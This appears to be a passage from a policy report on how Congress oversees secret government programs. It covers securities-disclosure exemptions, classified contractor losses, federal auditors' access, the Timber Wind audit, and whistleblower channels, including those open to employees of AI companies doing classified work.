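Congress adopted an exemption in what is now section 13(b)(3). Suppose an intelligence agency rents computing power from a listed data-center company through a front, and the company records the front as an ordinary customer. The agency's head can protect the company by giving it a "specific, written directive" under presidential authority. The directive must state the facts and circumstances it covers, and it expires after one year unless the agency head renews it in writing. The agency must keep a file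 of its directives and, every 1 October, summarize for the House and Senate intelligence committees the matters covered by directives in force during the previous year.

The exemption lifts only the duties in the paragraph on books and controls. The data-center company must still file its reports and may not mislead investors, for example by presenting the agency's payments as proof of booming commercial demand.

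It is less clear whether the exemption protects an employee who deliberately falsifies a record. The exemption in the 1977 draft covered several paragraphs of the bill, so neither disguised entries nor misleading statements to accountants would have been violations. The enacted exemption covers only paragraph (2). Congress later added paragraph (5), which forbids anyone from knowingly falsifying the records that paragraph (2) describes, but did not extend the exemption to it. A company lawyer would answer that paragraph (5) doesn't apply, because a company with no duty to keep an accurate record has no such record to falsify. Congress probably intended that reading, but the text doesn't settle the question.

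The draft was also narrower because it applied only where accurate books would probably disclose classified information. It required the president to review the directives each year and certify that they were lawful. The enacted version covers any "matters concerning the national security" and requires no yearly presidential review. In exchange, Congress gained the summary, whereas the draft would have sent copies only to the president.

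The summary is a weak safeguard because it arrives late. An agency that issues a directive on 2 October 2026 need not mention it to the committees until 1 October 2027, the day before the directive expires. The summary doesn't go to the defense or appropriations committees, or to the SEC. Since the law requires no public count of directives, outsiders can't tell how often agencies use them.

### The 2006 delegation

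On 5 May 2006 President George W. Bush assigned his function under this exemption to the director of national intelligence, in a memorandum published a week later in the Federal Register as *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (2006). Bush told the director to consult the heads of other agencies "as appropriate". An agency head who wants to excuse a company from the bookkeeping rules can therefore get authority from the director instead of the White House, and the president may never hear of the case. The memorandum did not change the one-year limit or the summary to the committees, which are set by statute.

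The delegation is probably still in force. The edition of the U.S. Code that the Government Publishing Office signed in August 2025 prints the memorandum beneath the section, with no note of a revocation. The director, whom President Trump chose in October 2026 to also lead a "Super Intelligence Force," could therefore authorize directives for companies that help with secret AI work.

### Lockheed Martin's classified losses

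Lockheed Martin has told investors that it has lost about $1.8 billion on a classified program in its Aeronautics division, but not what the program is. The division mostly builds aircraft, so the program probably involves one.

Lockheed holds a fixed-price contract for the first phase, with similar options for later ones. If costs rise, the government pays more, up to a limit, and Lockheed pays the rest. Accounting rules require a company to record the whole expected loss as soon as it expects a contract to cost more than it will bring in. Investors can therefore learn of an overrun before the company has spent the money.

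Lockheed reported an $80 million loss on a classified Aeronautics program in October 2024 and much larger losses in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed CEO Accused of Insider Trading in Investor Lawsuit* (2025). The later figures come from Lockheed Martin's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on 28 June 2026.

| Period | Loss | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | $80 million | A classified program in Aeronautics |
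| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.7 billion | All classified programs |
| All of 2024 | $2.0 billion | All classified programs, including the quarters above |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $950 million | The Aeronautics program |
| Total by June 2026 | About $1.8 billion | The Aeronautics program |
| Total by June 2026 | About $1.5 billion | A classified program in the missiles division |

Lockheed gave investors a fairly detailed explanation of the $950 million. It said that software had performed worse than planned, that discussions with the customer had changed the test plan, and that engineers had made safety-critical design changes after problems that included "a discrete event", which could mean anything from a failed test to an accident. Lockheed extended the schedule but did not publish the new dates, the customer's name or the number of items on order.

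Investors could judge that the loss mattered without knowing what the program was. Lockheed's shares fell almost 11 percent to $410.74 on 22 July 2025, when the company reported $1.6 billion in losses for the quarter, including those on two helicopter programs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lockheed Investor Sues After Classified Program Profit Hit* (2025). The fall cut the company's market value by roughly $11 billion.

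Six days later an investor, Muhammad Khan, sued Lockheed in federal court in New York. He claimed that the company had played down the risks in its government contracts and overstated its ability to deliver on time, according to KERA News' *Lockheed Martin sued over billions in reported losses* (2025). He wants to represent everyone who bought Lockheed shares between 23 January 2024 and 21 July 2025. Lockheed said it would defend itself vigorously.

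The plaintiffs amended the complaint in January 2026. Shareholders have also brought two derivative suits in Maryland, suing directors and managers on the company's behalf. In its mid-2026 report, Lockheed Martin listed all three cases, mentioned no ruling in any of them, and said it did not expect them to have a material effect.

Khan's side may have trouble proving its case. It must show that executives' statements about the programs were misleading when made, and much of the evidence is probably in classified cost and test records. State secrets kept the courts from settling the A-12 dispute. If the government objected to the use of classified records here, the investors could lose even if their complaint were justified.

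### Prospectuses from SpaceX and Anthropic

Frontier AI developers have only recently begun to face these rules, because a company that has never registered securities doesn't have to file reports. SpaceX, which launches military satellites and owns an AI developer, filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on 20 May 2026 to sell shares to the public for the first time. The form lists the company's main business under industrial code 7370, which covers computer programming and data processing, rather than a code for rockets.

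Rule 171 applies to SpaceX's prospectus, so the company can describe classified contracts only as far as the agencies involved allow. The SEC does not vouch for the rest, and the cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed on the adequacy or accuracy of this prospectus". Shareholders who learned of government work they disliked would have little power to stop it, because Elon Musk's special shares carry ten votes each and let him elect a majority of the board. SpaceX also intends to use exemptions from some governance rules that Nasdaq gives to companies controlled by one person.

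Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover risks, including the company's conflict with the Pentagon. Anthropic had rejected a condition that the government could use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply-chain risk".

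A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. The company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan also lists possible nationalization among the political risks.

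A legislator who read this would get a useful summary of a dispute that was already in the newspapers and the courts. Anthropic had to warn investors because it could lose customers over the dispute. If the company had accepted the Pentagon's terms and done the same work quietly, it would have had much less to warn them about, although Congress might have had more reason to ask questions.

### How small a $200 million contract looks

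Many government AI contracts are too small to interest investors. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier AI developers, for example, each had a ceiling (the most the government can spend) of $200 million, and the work may take several years. The table compares the full $200 million with company revenue, first as if the government spent it all in one year and then as if it spent it evenly over four years.

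| Company's yearly revenue | All $200 million in one year | $50 million a year for four years |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 5% | 1.25% |
| $20 billion | 1% | 0.25% |
| $40 billion | 0.5% | 0.125% |
| $80 billion | 0.25% | 0.0625% |

Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an item below 5 percent is probably not material, though they usually measure it against profit. A $200 million contract is at least 5 percent of revenue only if the company takes in $4 billion a year or less. A company with $40 billion in revenue would have to sign ten such contracts in a year to reach 5 percent. Lockheed's sales are about $20 billion a quarter, so $200 million is less than one day's sales.

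SEC staff warned in 1999 that companies cannot rely on a percentage alone to decide what is material. A small contract might be material if it exposed the company to a scandal or broke the law. Lockheed reported the $80 million loss in 2024, although it was only about 0.1 percent of a year's sales. But investors would have little reason to care about a routine, profitable contract to run AI models for a secret program, and a company could leave it out without using either secrecy rule.

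### What a legislator can learn from the reports

Company reports reveal the most about a secret program when it loses money under a fixed-price contract. Under a cost-reimbursable contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs, so taxpayers pay for most of an overrun. The contractor may earn a smaller fee but often has no loss to report, so legislators learn least from company reports about the contracts that put the most public money at risk.

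Cost-reimbursable work made up about 40 percent of Lockheed's sales in the second quarter of 2026, and about 74 percent in its Space division. A space program could therefore run far over budget without Lockheed making an announcement like the one about Aeronautics. Lockheed also reports each division's sales to the US government, which were $4.7 billion for Aeronautics that quarter, but it does not separate secret work from open work in those totals.

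The reports sometimes show what officials will soon ask Congress to fund. Lockheed Martin told investors that it and its partners were buying parts for later phases of the Aeronautics program before they had contracts for those phases. It may not recover that money if the customer does not fund them. On the missiles program, it thought the government would probably take up its remaining options, partly because of the funding it expected. When appropriators vote, they may find that a contractor has already spent heavily on the assumption that they will agree, as the Army had before Stimson met the leaders of Congress in 1944.

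A representative outside the defense committees can't tell from Lockheed's report whether the program is worth having. But because the report is public, he can quote the $1.8 billion on the House floor and ask officials why the schedule slipped. Senator Rockefeller knew far more about Stellar Wind but could not have told his colleagues even that much. A member briefed on the Aeronautics program would have to be more careful than an unbriefed one, since confirming a public guess could reveal a secret.

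## Auditors of secret programs

A representative who quotes Lockheed's losses on the House floor still can't read the contract to see what went wrong, but auditors sometimes can. Congress relies on GAO and on cleared committee staff. Most large departments also have an inspector general, who audits and investigates the agency from inside and also reports to Congress. Officials can lawfully withhold some information from each of them.

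### GAO and the intelligence agencies

Federal law requires agencies to give GAO the records it needs for an audit. If an agency refuses, the Comptroller General can send its head a written demand, report the refusal to Congress and the president, and then sue. But GAO can't sue over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, so in those cases it can do no more than report the refusal.

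GAO also can't examine the CIA's unvouchered funds, which the director accounts for with a certificate instead of receipts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive on dealings with GAO, *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), gives GAO no authority to do so.

Congress required the directive in 2010 after a long dispute. In GAO's *Requests for Intelligence Information*, a memo from around 1980, the Comptroller General told staff to take "particular care" with intelligence work. The agencies resisted anyway. McClanahan, a lawyer who testified to House appropriators on the subject, quotes a complaint that their resistance had "greatly impeded GAO's work", even for the intelligence committees. He calls the law that followed a middle course, because Congress left the details to the executive. Under the U.S. Code's *Information access by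 the Comptroller General of the United States*, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the agencies, writes the rules on what GAO may see and may amend them after consulting the Comptroller General.

The rules bar agencies from refusing GAO categorically, or from withholding information merely because the national intelligence budget pays for a program. But agencies must withhold information on sources, methods and covert action. They also generally keep GAO out of reviews of intelligence collection, analysis, counterintelligence and funding, which they treat as the intelligence committees' business. GAO would probably get an answer if it asked how the NRO hires its contractors, but probably not if it asked whether a new spy satellite was worth the money.

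GAO has used the access it gained. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016) cites a June 2014 Senate hearing as a sign of GAO's revived role. At the hearing, Senator Thomas Carper said the government lacked "the full picture" of who was working as a contractor for the intelligence agencies, or why.

### Auditors inside the Pentagon

GAO has a stronger legal claim to see secret weapons programs, because most of them are not intelligence activities, but it had practical difficulty auditing them. In 1988 GAO reported that the Pentagon could not say how many special access programs it had. The department kept no complete list, citing security, and no central office knew about all of them, so GAO had no full list from which to choose programs to examine. A year later GAO found that some reviewing organizations had trouble getting access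 in time, and that the Air Force and Navy were not fully reporting their programs to the department.

Pressure from Congress improved oversight of the secret programs. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992), the Pentagon centralized its own oversight, and the inspector general and the services' audit agencies examined more of the programs.

The Defense Department's inspector general has broad access to the department's records, but the defense secretary can stop an audit that involves operational plans, intelligence or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The inspector general must then tell the congressional committees within 30 days, and the secretary must send them his reasons. The CIA's director has a similar power over that agency's inspector general. This arrangement is better than GAO's because Congress must be told when an official blocks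 an audit.

The Pentagon office has embarrassed its own department. *The Big Ones*, a Los Angeles Times list of scandals that the office uncovered, includes the Navy's A-12 aircraft. Several officials lost their jobs after a 1990 report showed that the Navy had withheld bad news about the program.

Committee staff read budget papers, question officials and prepare hearings, but there are too few of them to check a contractor's invoices or inspect a test site. They can, however, get Congress to order someone else to do so.

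### Timber Wind

In 1987 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office working on defenses against ballistic missiles, began developing a nuclear-powered rocket to intercept them. Engineers hoped its reactor, fueled by millions of coated uranium particles, would produce more thrust for its weight than any rival design. The office made the project a special access program called Timber Wind, budgeted about $139 million for it through 1991, and limited knowledge of it to about 100 people.

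Congress knew something about the program. Three committee aides had access, and committees held hearings starting in March 1988. That year Congress ordered a review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. In January 1991 the board recommended ending special access to allow open debate about the technology, including its safety and health risks.

On 2 April 1991 the Federation of American Scientists made the project public. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Nuclear Rocket Described by Scientists* (1991) reported the federation's claim that planners envisioned a test flight with the reactor running inside the atmosphere. American safety policy allowed a reactor to start only after its spacecraft was in a stable orbit. Aftergood, who had learned of the project from someone with authorized access, asked the Pentagon's inspector general in September to investigate.

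The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The TIMBER WIND Special Access Program* (December 1992) found that officials had "not adequately justified" special access. Pentagon rules required a written explanation of why normal security would not be enough, but the project's managers had never explained why the existing secrecy system for nuclear information was inadequate. Their own office had relied on that system to protect its X-ray laser. The auditors asked for documents showing how closely officials had examined the question and learned that there were none.

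The managers' stated reasons did not survive the audit well:

| Reason given in 1987 | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Hide the link between the reactor and missile defense | The office's mission was public, and an unclassified study had already considered this use |
| Keep the Soviet Union from copying or countering the rocket | The United States had openly worked on nuclear rockets in the 1960s and 1970s |
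| Gain a lead by having an engine in three to five years | Experts thought the technology needed 17 years |

One official told the auditors that the program was also kept secret because some of his colleagues worried that the Soviet Union might see the rocket as a breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The auditors rejected this reason because an executive order forbade classifying information to conceal violations of law. They also found that the Air Force, which took over the work in October 1991, had refused to acknowledge its connection with Timber Wind because of the leak. The same order forbade secrecy meant to prevent embarrassment.

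The auditors found less support for Aftergood's other charges. They did not find that officials had kept Congress uninformed, and they found no illegal or improper tests. They did find preliminary plans for a flight test, but in orbit. They stopped examining the test plans once they saw that the program could not afford a flight, so their work on this point was thin.

The Pentagon disputed the main finding. Its deputy under secretary for security policy argued that the theory was public but the department's effort to build a working weapon from it was not. This was a fair point, since a rival would like to know which of many published ideas the Pentagon is paying for. But ordinary classification can protect such a fact, and nobody had shown that it was inadequate here. The managers did win one correction. After looking at the law again, the auditors withdrew the draft's suggestion that the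 project might have broken the Atomic Energy Act.

Special access also kept out people who could have challenged the schedule. Only 12 Energy Department employees knew of the project, and the joint committee that should have divided responsibility between the two departments never considered it. The audit began after an outsider complained, and by the time it appeared, the money had been spent and the Pentagon had ended Timber Wind's special access status.

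### Accounts that may lawfully mislead

Inspectors general also oversee the yearly audits of their agencies' financial statements. Since October 2018, Statement 56, *Classified Activities*, issued by the board that sets federal accounting standards, has let agencies alter those statements to protect classified information. An agency may move amounts between lines as long as its overall results stay the same. It may also leave one of its units out of its own accounts and let another agency report it. Interpretations of Statement 56, which may themselves be classified, can permit changes to the overall results.

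If a naval agency spends $700 million on piers and $300 million on secret seabed microphones, its public financial statement may show $1 billion for piers. Auditors with clearances can know the true amounts and still approve the statement, because accounting standards permit the change. Every agency must include a general note that the standards allow such changes, whether or not it has made any, so readers can't tell from the note which accounts have been changed.

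Statement 56 governs reports and gives no agency any money or any new purpose for it, so it is narrower than the permission for secret spending that some critics have described. Congress had also allowed the CIA's funds to pass through other agencies' budgets since 1949. The main harm of Statement 56 is that a public statement may pass its audit and still contain untrue lines.

The Pentagon has never passed a department-wide audit, and in November 2026 it failed its ninth in a row. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), a Reuters report, 14 of its 25 separately audited units passed, up from 11. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, which relays Breaking Defense, counts 12, with four more expected by February 2027. The Pentagon said in a press release, quoted in Truthdig's *Pentagon Fails 9th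 Straight Audit, Can’t Account for $2 Trillion* (2026), that clean opinions "will cover" 56 percent of assets, so Reuters probably counted some opinions that were still pending. Congress has given the department until fiscal 2028 to pass as a whole.

Failure here means that the auditors lacked enough reliable records to form an opinion (The Spokesman-Review, *Pentagon fails its financial audit for sixth straight year*), not that they found theft. The 2025 audit identified 26 serious weaknesses and found that the Pentagon had left a pool of spare parts for the F-35 fighter out of its accounts and could not show what was in it or what it was worth (Noury, 2025, *Pentagon fails financial audit for 8th year in a row*). If the department can lose track of parts for an airplane that isn't secret, a legislator who finds a gap in the accounts can't easily tell a hidden program from bad bookkeeping.

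Some secret agencies do better. The NRO, whose unspent billions surprised Congress in the 1990s, received a clean audit opinion in 2023, and the Pentagon expects two more intelligence agencies to get one by February 2027. Auditors with security clearances can evidently check secret accounts. But a clean opinion only means that the figures are fairly presented under the accounting rules. It would not have shown whether Timber Wind was a sensible project.

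### The removals of 2025

On 24 January 2025 President Trump fired 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that the firings covered all but two of the cabinet departments' inspectors general. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities".

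In 2022 Congress had required presidents to give it 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, along with "detailed and case-specific reasons", according to Law & Crime's quotation of the law. Trump gave neither. Storch and seven others he had fired sued in February 2025. On 24 September Judge Ana Reyes wrote that Trump had violated the law but refused to reinstate them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She reasoned that losing 30 days in office was not irreparable harm, since Trump could give notice and fire them again. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS Inspector General* quotes her as saying they "deserved better from their government".

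She did not decide whether the Constitution allows Congress to limit the president in this way, or whether the eight are owed back pay. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* shows that she paused the case to await a Supreme Court decision on presidential firings. The case resumed in July 2026, when she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

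The judge was right that 30 days is a short time in office, but the notice also protects Congress by giving committee members time to ask a departing inspector general what he was investigating, including work too secret to appear in a public report. Nothing in the emails suggests that Trump fired these officials over a secret program, but their successors know that a president can remove them overnight and that a court may not reinstate them.

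The law on GAO's access to intelligence agencies did not change with the removals, and the Pentagon inspector general's office was still publishing audits in late 2026. It is harder to know whether officials became less willing to open secret programs to auditors, because the public learns of a refusal only if someone complains. The 2011 directive requires an intelligence agency that refuses a GAO request to explain the refusal to GAO and send a copy to the national intelligence director's office.

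### Whether auditors leak

The main objection to wider auditing is that it spreads secrets. In a 1989 paper, the Congressional Research Service recorded opponents' fear that new reporting rules would accidentally expose intelligence budgets and help foreign spies.

The leaks in this history, from Fuchs to Snowden, mostly came from people who worked on the secrets. The person who told Aftergood about Timber Wind had authorized access to it, as did Stewart Nozette, a scientist who joined the program around 1990. The FBI later accused Nozette of selling secrets to an agent posing as an Israeli intelligence officer (Federation of American Scientists, 2009), and he pleaded guilty to attempted espionage in 2011.

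Overseers have sometimes been at fault too. James Wolfe, the Senate Intelligence Committee's director of security, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, though prosecutors did not charge him with leaking classified information. Comparing leaks by auditors with leaks by program staff also favors the auditors, because far more people have worked on secret programs than have audited them, and a government might keep quiet about an auditor's leak. However, GAO staff face the same penalties for disclosure as the agencies' own employees, as PolicyRisk notes in its summary of the access law.

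A stronger reason for caution is that one auditor might know about many programs. Nozette said he had held clearances for more than 20 special access programs, which would have made him far more valuable to a foreign intelligence service than an engineer who knew about one. An auditor cleared for every program would be similarly valuable. The Pentagon can reduce that risk by clearing auditors for one program at a time, as it does with engineers. Clearing five auditors for Timber Wind would have raised the number of people who knew about it from about 100 to 105.

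## Whistleblowers on secret programs

The auditors looked into Timber Wind only after someone with access told an outsider about it, probably in breach of secrecy rules. Since 1998, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act has given people who work for intelligence agencies a lawful way to take complaints to the congressional intelligence committees without exposing secrets on the way. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a Congressional Research Service history, quotes lawmakers' finding that Congress has a "need to know" of alleged wrongdoing in the executive branch.

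### The procedure and its deadlines

The act covers employees and contractors of the intelligence community's 18 agencies and offices. They can complain to their own agency's inspector general or to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, whose remit covers all 18.

The complaint must involve an "urgent concern", which can be a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity, as long as it is a matter of national security and not a policy disagreement. Punishing someone for reporting such a problem also qualifies, and so does lying to Congress about the funding or operation of an intelligence activity or willfully withholding an important fact about it. The act therefore covers a complaint from an insider who finds officials illegally hiding an intelligence program from Congress. Lawfully reporting a program to only a few members probably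 would not count as an urgent concern.

If an analyst complains on 1 March, the inspector general has until 15 March to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If so, the complaint goes to the director of national intelligence, who must send it to the intelligence committees within seven days, by 22 March at the latest.

If the inspector general does not find the analyst's complaint credible, the analyst may still take it to the committees, but must first notify the director through the inspector general and follow the director's instructions on protecting secrets. The law sets no deadline for those instructions, and no court can review how officials handle the complaint.

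It is less clear whether a complainant can still inform the committees after the inspector general decides that a complaint is not urgent. DeVine reads the 1998 law as allowing it, but a chart in the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) shows the process ending there. The office received seven urgent-concern complaints in the six months to March 2026 and sent none to Congress. It found three not urgent and two complainants ineligible, one person withdrew, and one case was still open. Some of these decisions look reasonable. One complaint, for example, was about how an agency had handled an individual employment dispute.

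### The Ukraine complaint

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden and his son. Michael Atkinson, then the inspector general, found the complaint urgent and apparently credible, and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on the fourteenth day.

Maguire then had seven days to send the complaint to Congress, but he consulted the White House counsel's office first. It told him that executive privilege, a president's claim to keep certain communications from Congress, covered much of the complaint. On 3 September the Justice Department advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the president is not a member of the intelligence community and his phone call was not an intelligence activity. Atkinson had argued that foreign interference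 in elections fell within the director's responsibilities.

Congress found out because Atkinson wrote to the House Intelligence Committee that Maguire was withholding a complaint. Another part of the law requires the inspector general to tell the committees about any disagreement with the director that they can't resolve. Maguire sent the complaint on 25 September, more than three weeks late, after the White House had released its record of the call. The House impeached Trump that December, and Trump fired Atkinson the following April.

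In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general "sole authority" to decide whether a complaint is urgent. It also removed a requirement that complaints to the intelligence community's inspector general concern matters under the authority of the director of national intelligence. The Justice Department had relied on that requirement for part of its argument. Neither change dealt with executive privilege.

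### The complaint about Gabbard

The next major complaint stalled at a different point. It was about Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence until June 2026. An intelligence employee alleged that the distribution of a highly classified report had been "restricted for political purposes" and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department, also for political reasons. Press reports linked the complaint to an intercepted conversation between two foreigners about someone close to Trump.

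Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the complainant's lawyers, gives a chronology. The complainant completed the filing on 21 May 2025. On 4 June Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, decided that the allegations would be urgent if true but could not tell whether they were credible. On 6 June the complainant asked for the director's instructions on contacting the committees. On 9 June, after seeing new evidence, Johnson found that the first allegation did not appear credible, but she still could not assess the second.

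The inspector general's office asked Gabbard's lawyers for the instructions at least once a month. On 2 February 2026, after nearly eight months, Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, hand-carried the complaint to the Gang of Eight. The members had to return it after reading it. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026) attributes the delay to classification disputes, a government shutdown and turnover in Gabbard's office.

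Gabbard called the charge that she had hidden the complaint a "blatant lie". In *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress*, Martina reports Gabbard's argument that the 21-day limit applies only to complaints found both urgent and apparently credible, and that nobody told her until 4 December that she had to issue instructions. She was right about the limit, but the complainant was using the direct route, which doesn't depend on credibility, and officials in her office had been receiving requests for instructions since June. Her general counsel correctly replied that the law sets no timeline for the instructions, so the eight-month delay may not have broken any deadline.

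Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, agreed with the inspectors general that the complaint was not credible. Fox wrote that he would probably not have called it urgent. Nobody seems to have settled whether the second allegation was true.

Some of the Gang of Eight then asked for the underlying intelligence report. Gabbard's office cited executive privilege and refused to provide an unredacted copy, according to a letter from the senior Democrats on the two committees (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The Democrats called the privilege claim unprecedented. On 24 February they wrote that the complainant still had no instructions for meeting the full committees.

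### Telling the wrong person

The complainant's first filing, in April 2025, was a single page. It left out compartmented information because the complainant did not know who in the inspector general's office would read it. Whistleblower Aid says investigators then requested the secret evidence and specified where to submit it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, Gabbard blamed the complainant for including such material and said the complaint had to stay in a safe as a result.

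The complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, offered to meet lawmakers or their staff. Gabbard's general counsel warned that Bakaj or his client could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed secrets at such a meeting, according to the Associated Press' *Gabbard's office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026). The complainant could lawfully tell a committee member that a complaint existed and when it was filed, but not what was in it.

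Insiders on special access programs have a harder time reporting wrongdoing to Congress. Suppose an engineer on a stealth aircraft learns that managers have faked test results. She may not know whether the defense secretary has waived the program's reports to Congress, so she can't tell whether every member of the Armed Services Committee may be told about the program or only the committee's leaders. She may commit a crime if she describes the plane to her own representative, because the Espionage Act punishes giving defense secrets to someone not entitled to receive them, and members of Congress don't have a need to know just because they hold office. Prosecutors might hesitate to charge her, but she could lose her clearance, and therefore her job, without a trial.

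The 1998 act would not help her much even if she understood it. It sends complaints to the intelligence committees, not to the defense committees that oversee her program. She also might not qualify to use it, because it covers people who work for intelligence agencies. The inspector general's latest report describes a complainant who alleged that a defense contractor had used top secret information in products it sold to foreign militaries. The office ruled the complainant ineligible because their employer was not part of the intelligence community or a contractor to it, and passed the allegation to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies.

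The Pentagon's inspector general is probably the engineer's safest choice too, since that office can find out who has access. An inspector general may still struggle to check what she reports. The intelligence community's inspector general has a legal right to "direct access" to information but no technical means of opening most records outside the director's own office. Staff there often have to ask the agency concerned, which may include people close to the subject of the complaint. The office warned that this creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction".

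### Protection from reprisal

The 1998 act gave complainants a procedure but no protection from punishment for using it. President Barack Obama ordered protections in 2012, and Congress made them law in 2014. They bar agencies from firing or demoting intelligence employees, or revoking their clearances, for making a lawful report.

Congress did not extend the protections against reprisals to intelligence contractors until January 2018, nearly five years after Edward Snowden's leaks. Snowden, who worked at the NSA for a contractor, claimed that official channels offered someone in his position no protection. He was right about reprisals, although the 1998 procedure was open to him. A separate law protects employees of other defense contractors who report serious wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. Neither law protects leaks to the press.

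Enforcement of the protections against reprisal is weak. An inspector general who finds a reprisal can recommend a remedy, but under the 2012 directive the agency's head need only "carefully consider" it. A complainant who has exhausted the agency's process may ask for an external panel of three inspectors general, but the intelligence community's inspector general can decline to convene one, and the agency can reject its advice. A complainant can't sue over a revoked clearance. The agency also wins if it shows that it would probably have taken the same action without the disclosure.

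In the six months to March 2026, the inspector general's office completed six reprisal investigations and upheld one in part. In one unsuccessful case, a contractor's employee alleged that two officials had cut off the employee's access to computer systems and urged the employer to end the employee's contract. The low success rate may mean that many claims are weak or that reprisals are hard to prove. At the end of March, the office was still evaluating 28 requests for external panels.

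The law also bars inspectors general from naming a complainant without consent, with some exceptions, but DeVine notes that the ban does not apply to journalists or members of Congress who learn the name.

### David Grusch's claims

David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, made the most widely publicized recent allegation that officials were hiding programs from Congress. He had represented the National Reconnaissance Office on a Pentagon task force that studied unidentified objects. On 26 July 2023 he told a House subcommittee that the government had for decades run a secret program to recover and copy crashed craft of "non-human" origin. He had not seen such a craft himself, but he said that he had interviewed more than 40 witnesses, that officials had denied him access to the program, and that he had suffered reprisals.

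Grusch also described how companies might be paying for the work. Defense contractors do research of their own choosing and can charge part of the cost to the government as overhead on their other contracts. A company that spends $100 million on its own research might recover $60 million this way, without any appropriator approving the projects. Grusch agreed when a congressman asked whether companies were overcharging the government and putting the money into hidden programs. He offered details only in a closed session.

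The practice of reimbursing research costs billions of dollars a year, so the method he described is possible, but that does not show that anyone used it. His lawyers said he had complained that officials concealed information from Congress, and that the intelligence community's inspector general had found the complaint credible and urgent. They also said the complaint had not dealt with the specifics of the secrets.

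Congress took the allegations seriously. In December 2022 it had created a secure channel for reporting hidden programs on unidentified objects to a Pentagon office, the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, and released people who used it from their nondisclosure agreements. In 2023 the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed barring companies from recovering the cost of research on material related to such objects unless they had shown it to the office. The Senate also passed a plan for a review board that could take possession of recovered objects. The final law that December left out the board but required agencies to send their records on the subject to the National Archives.

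In March 2024 the Pentagon office published a review of government records going back to 1945. The office interviewed about 30 people and found no evidence that the government or any company had ever possessed alien technology. It concluded that some witnesses had mistaken real secret programs for alien ones, and that much of the story came from a small group repeating it to one another. In 2021 an intelligence program widened its secrecy rules to cover recovered craft, but it never recovered any, and officials closed the program. The office found no sign that anyone had illegally withheld information from Congress.

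Grusch's supporters object that the Pentagon was investigating itself. The office's former director said Grusch had declined to speak to it, so the review did not test his full account. The review's findings are still better supported than his claims, whose public basis is what others told him. Someone with partial access can hear about several real programs and connect them wrongly, and the people who could correct the mistake may not be allowed to.

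### AI company employees on classified work

An employee of an AI company that runs models for an intelligence agency under contract can use the 1998 procedure and has the 2018 protections. Dangerous behavior by a model on a secret network could count as a "deficiency" in an intelligence activity, though officials might answer that the complaint is only a difference of opinion about acceptable risk. On an ordinary military contract, the employee would probably have to go to the Pentagon's inspector general. If the company donates the service without a contract, the employee may not count as a contractor's employee and could be ineligible, like the complainant in the 2026 report.

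Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but a dangerous AI system may break no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, which backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns.

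A California law on frontier AI, passed in September 2025, partly fills this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a "catastrophic risk", such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It covers only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and it excludes risks from lawful federal activity, which could rule out much secret government work. California also can't authorize anyone to give its attorney general classified information.

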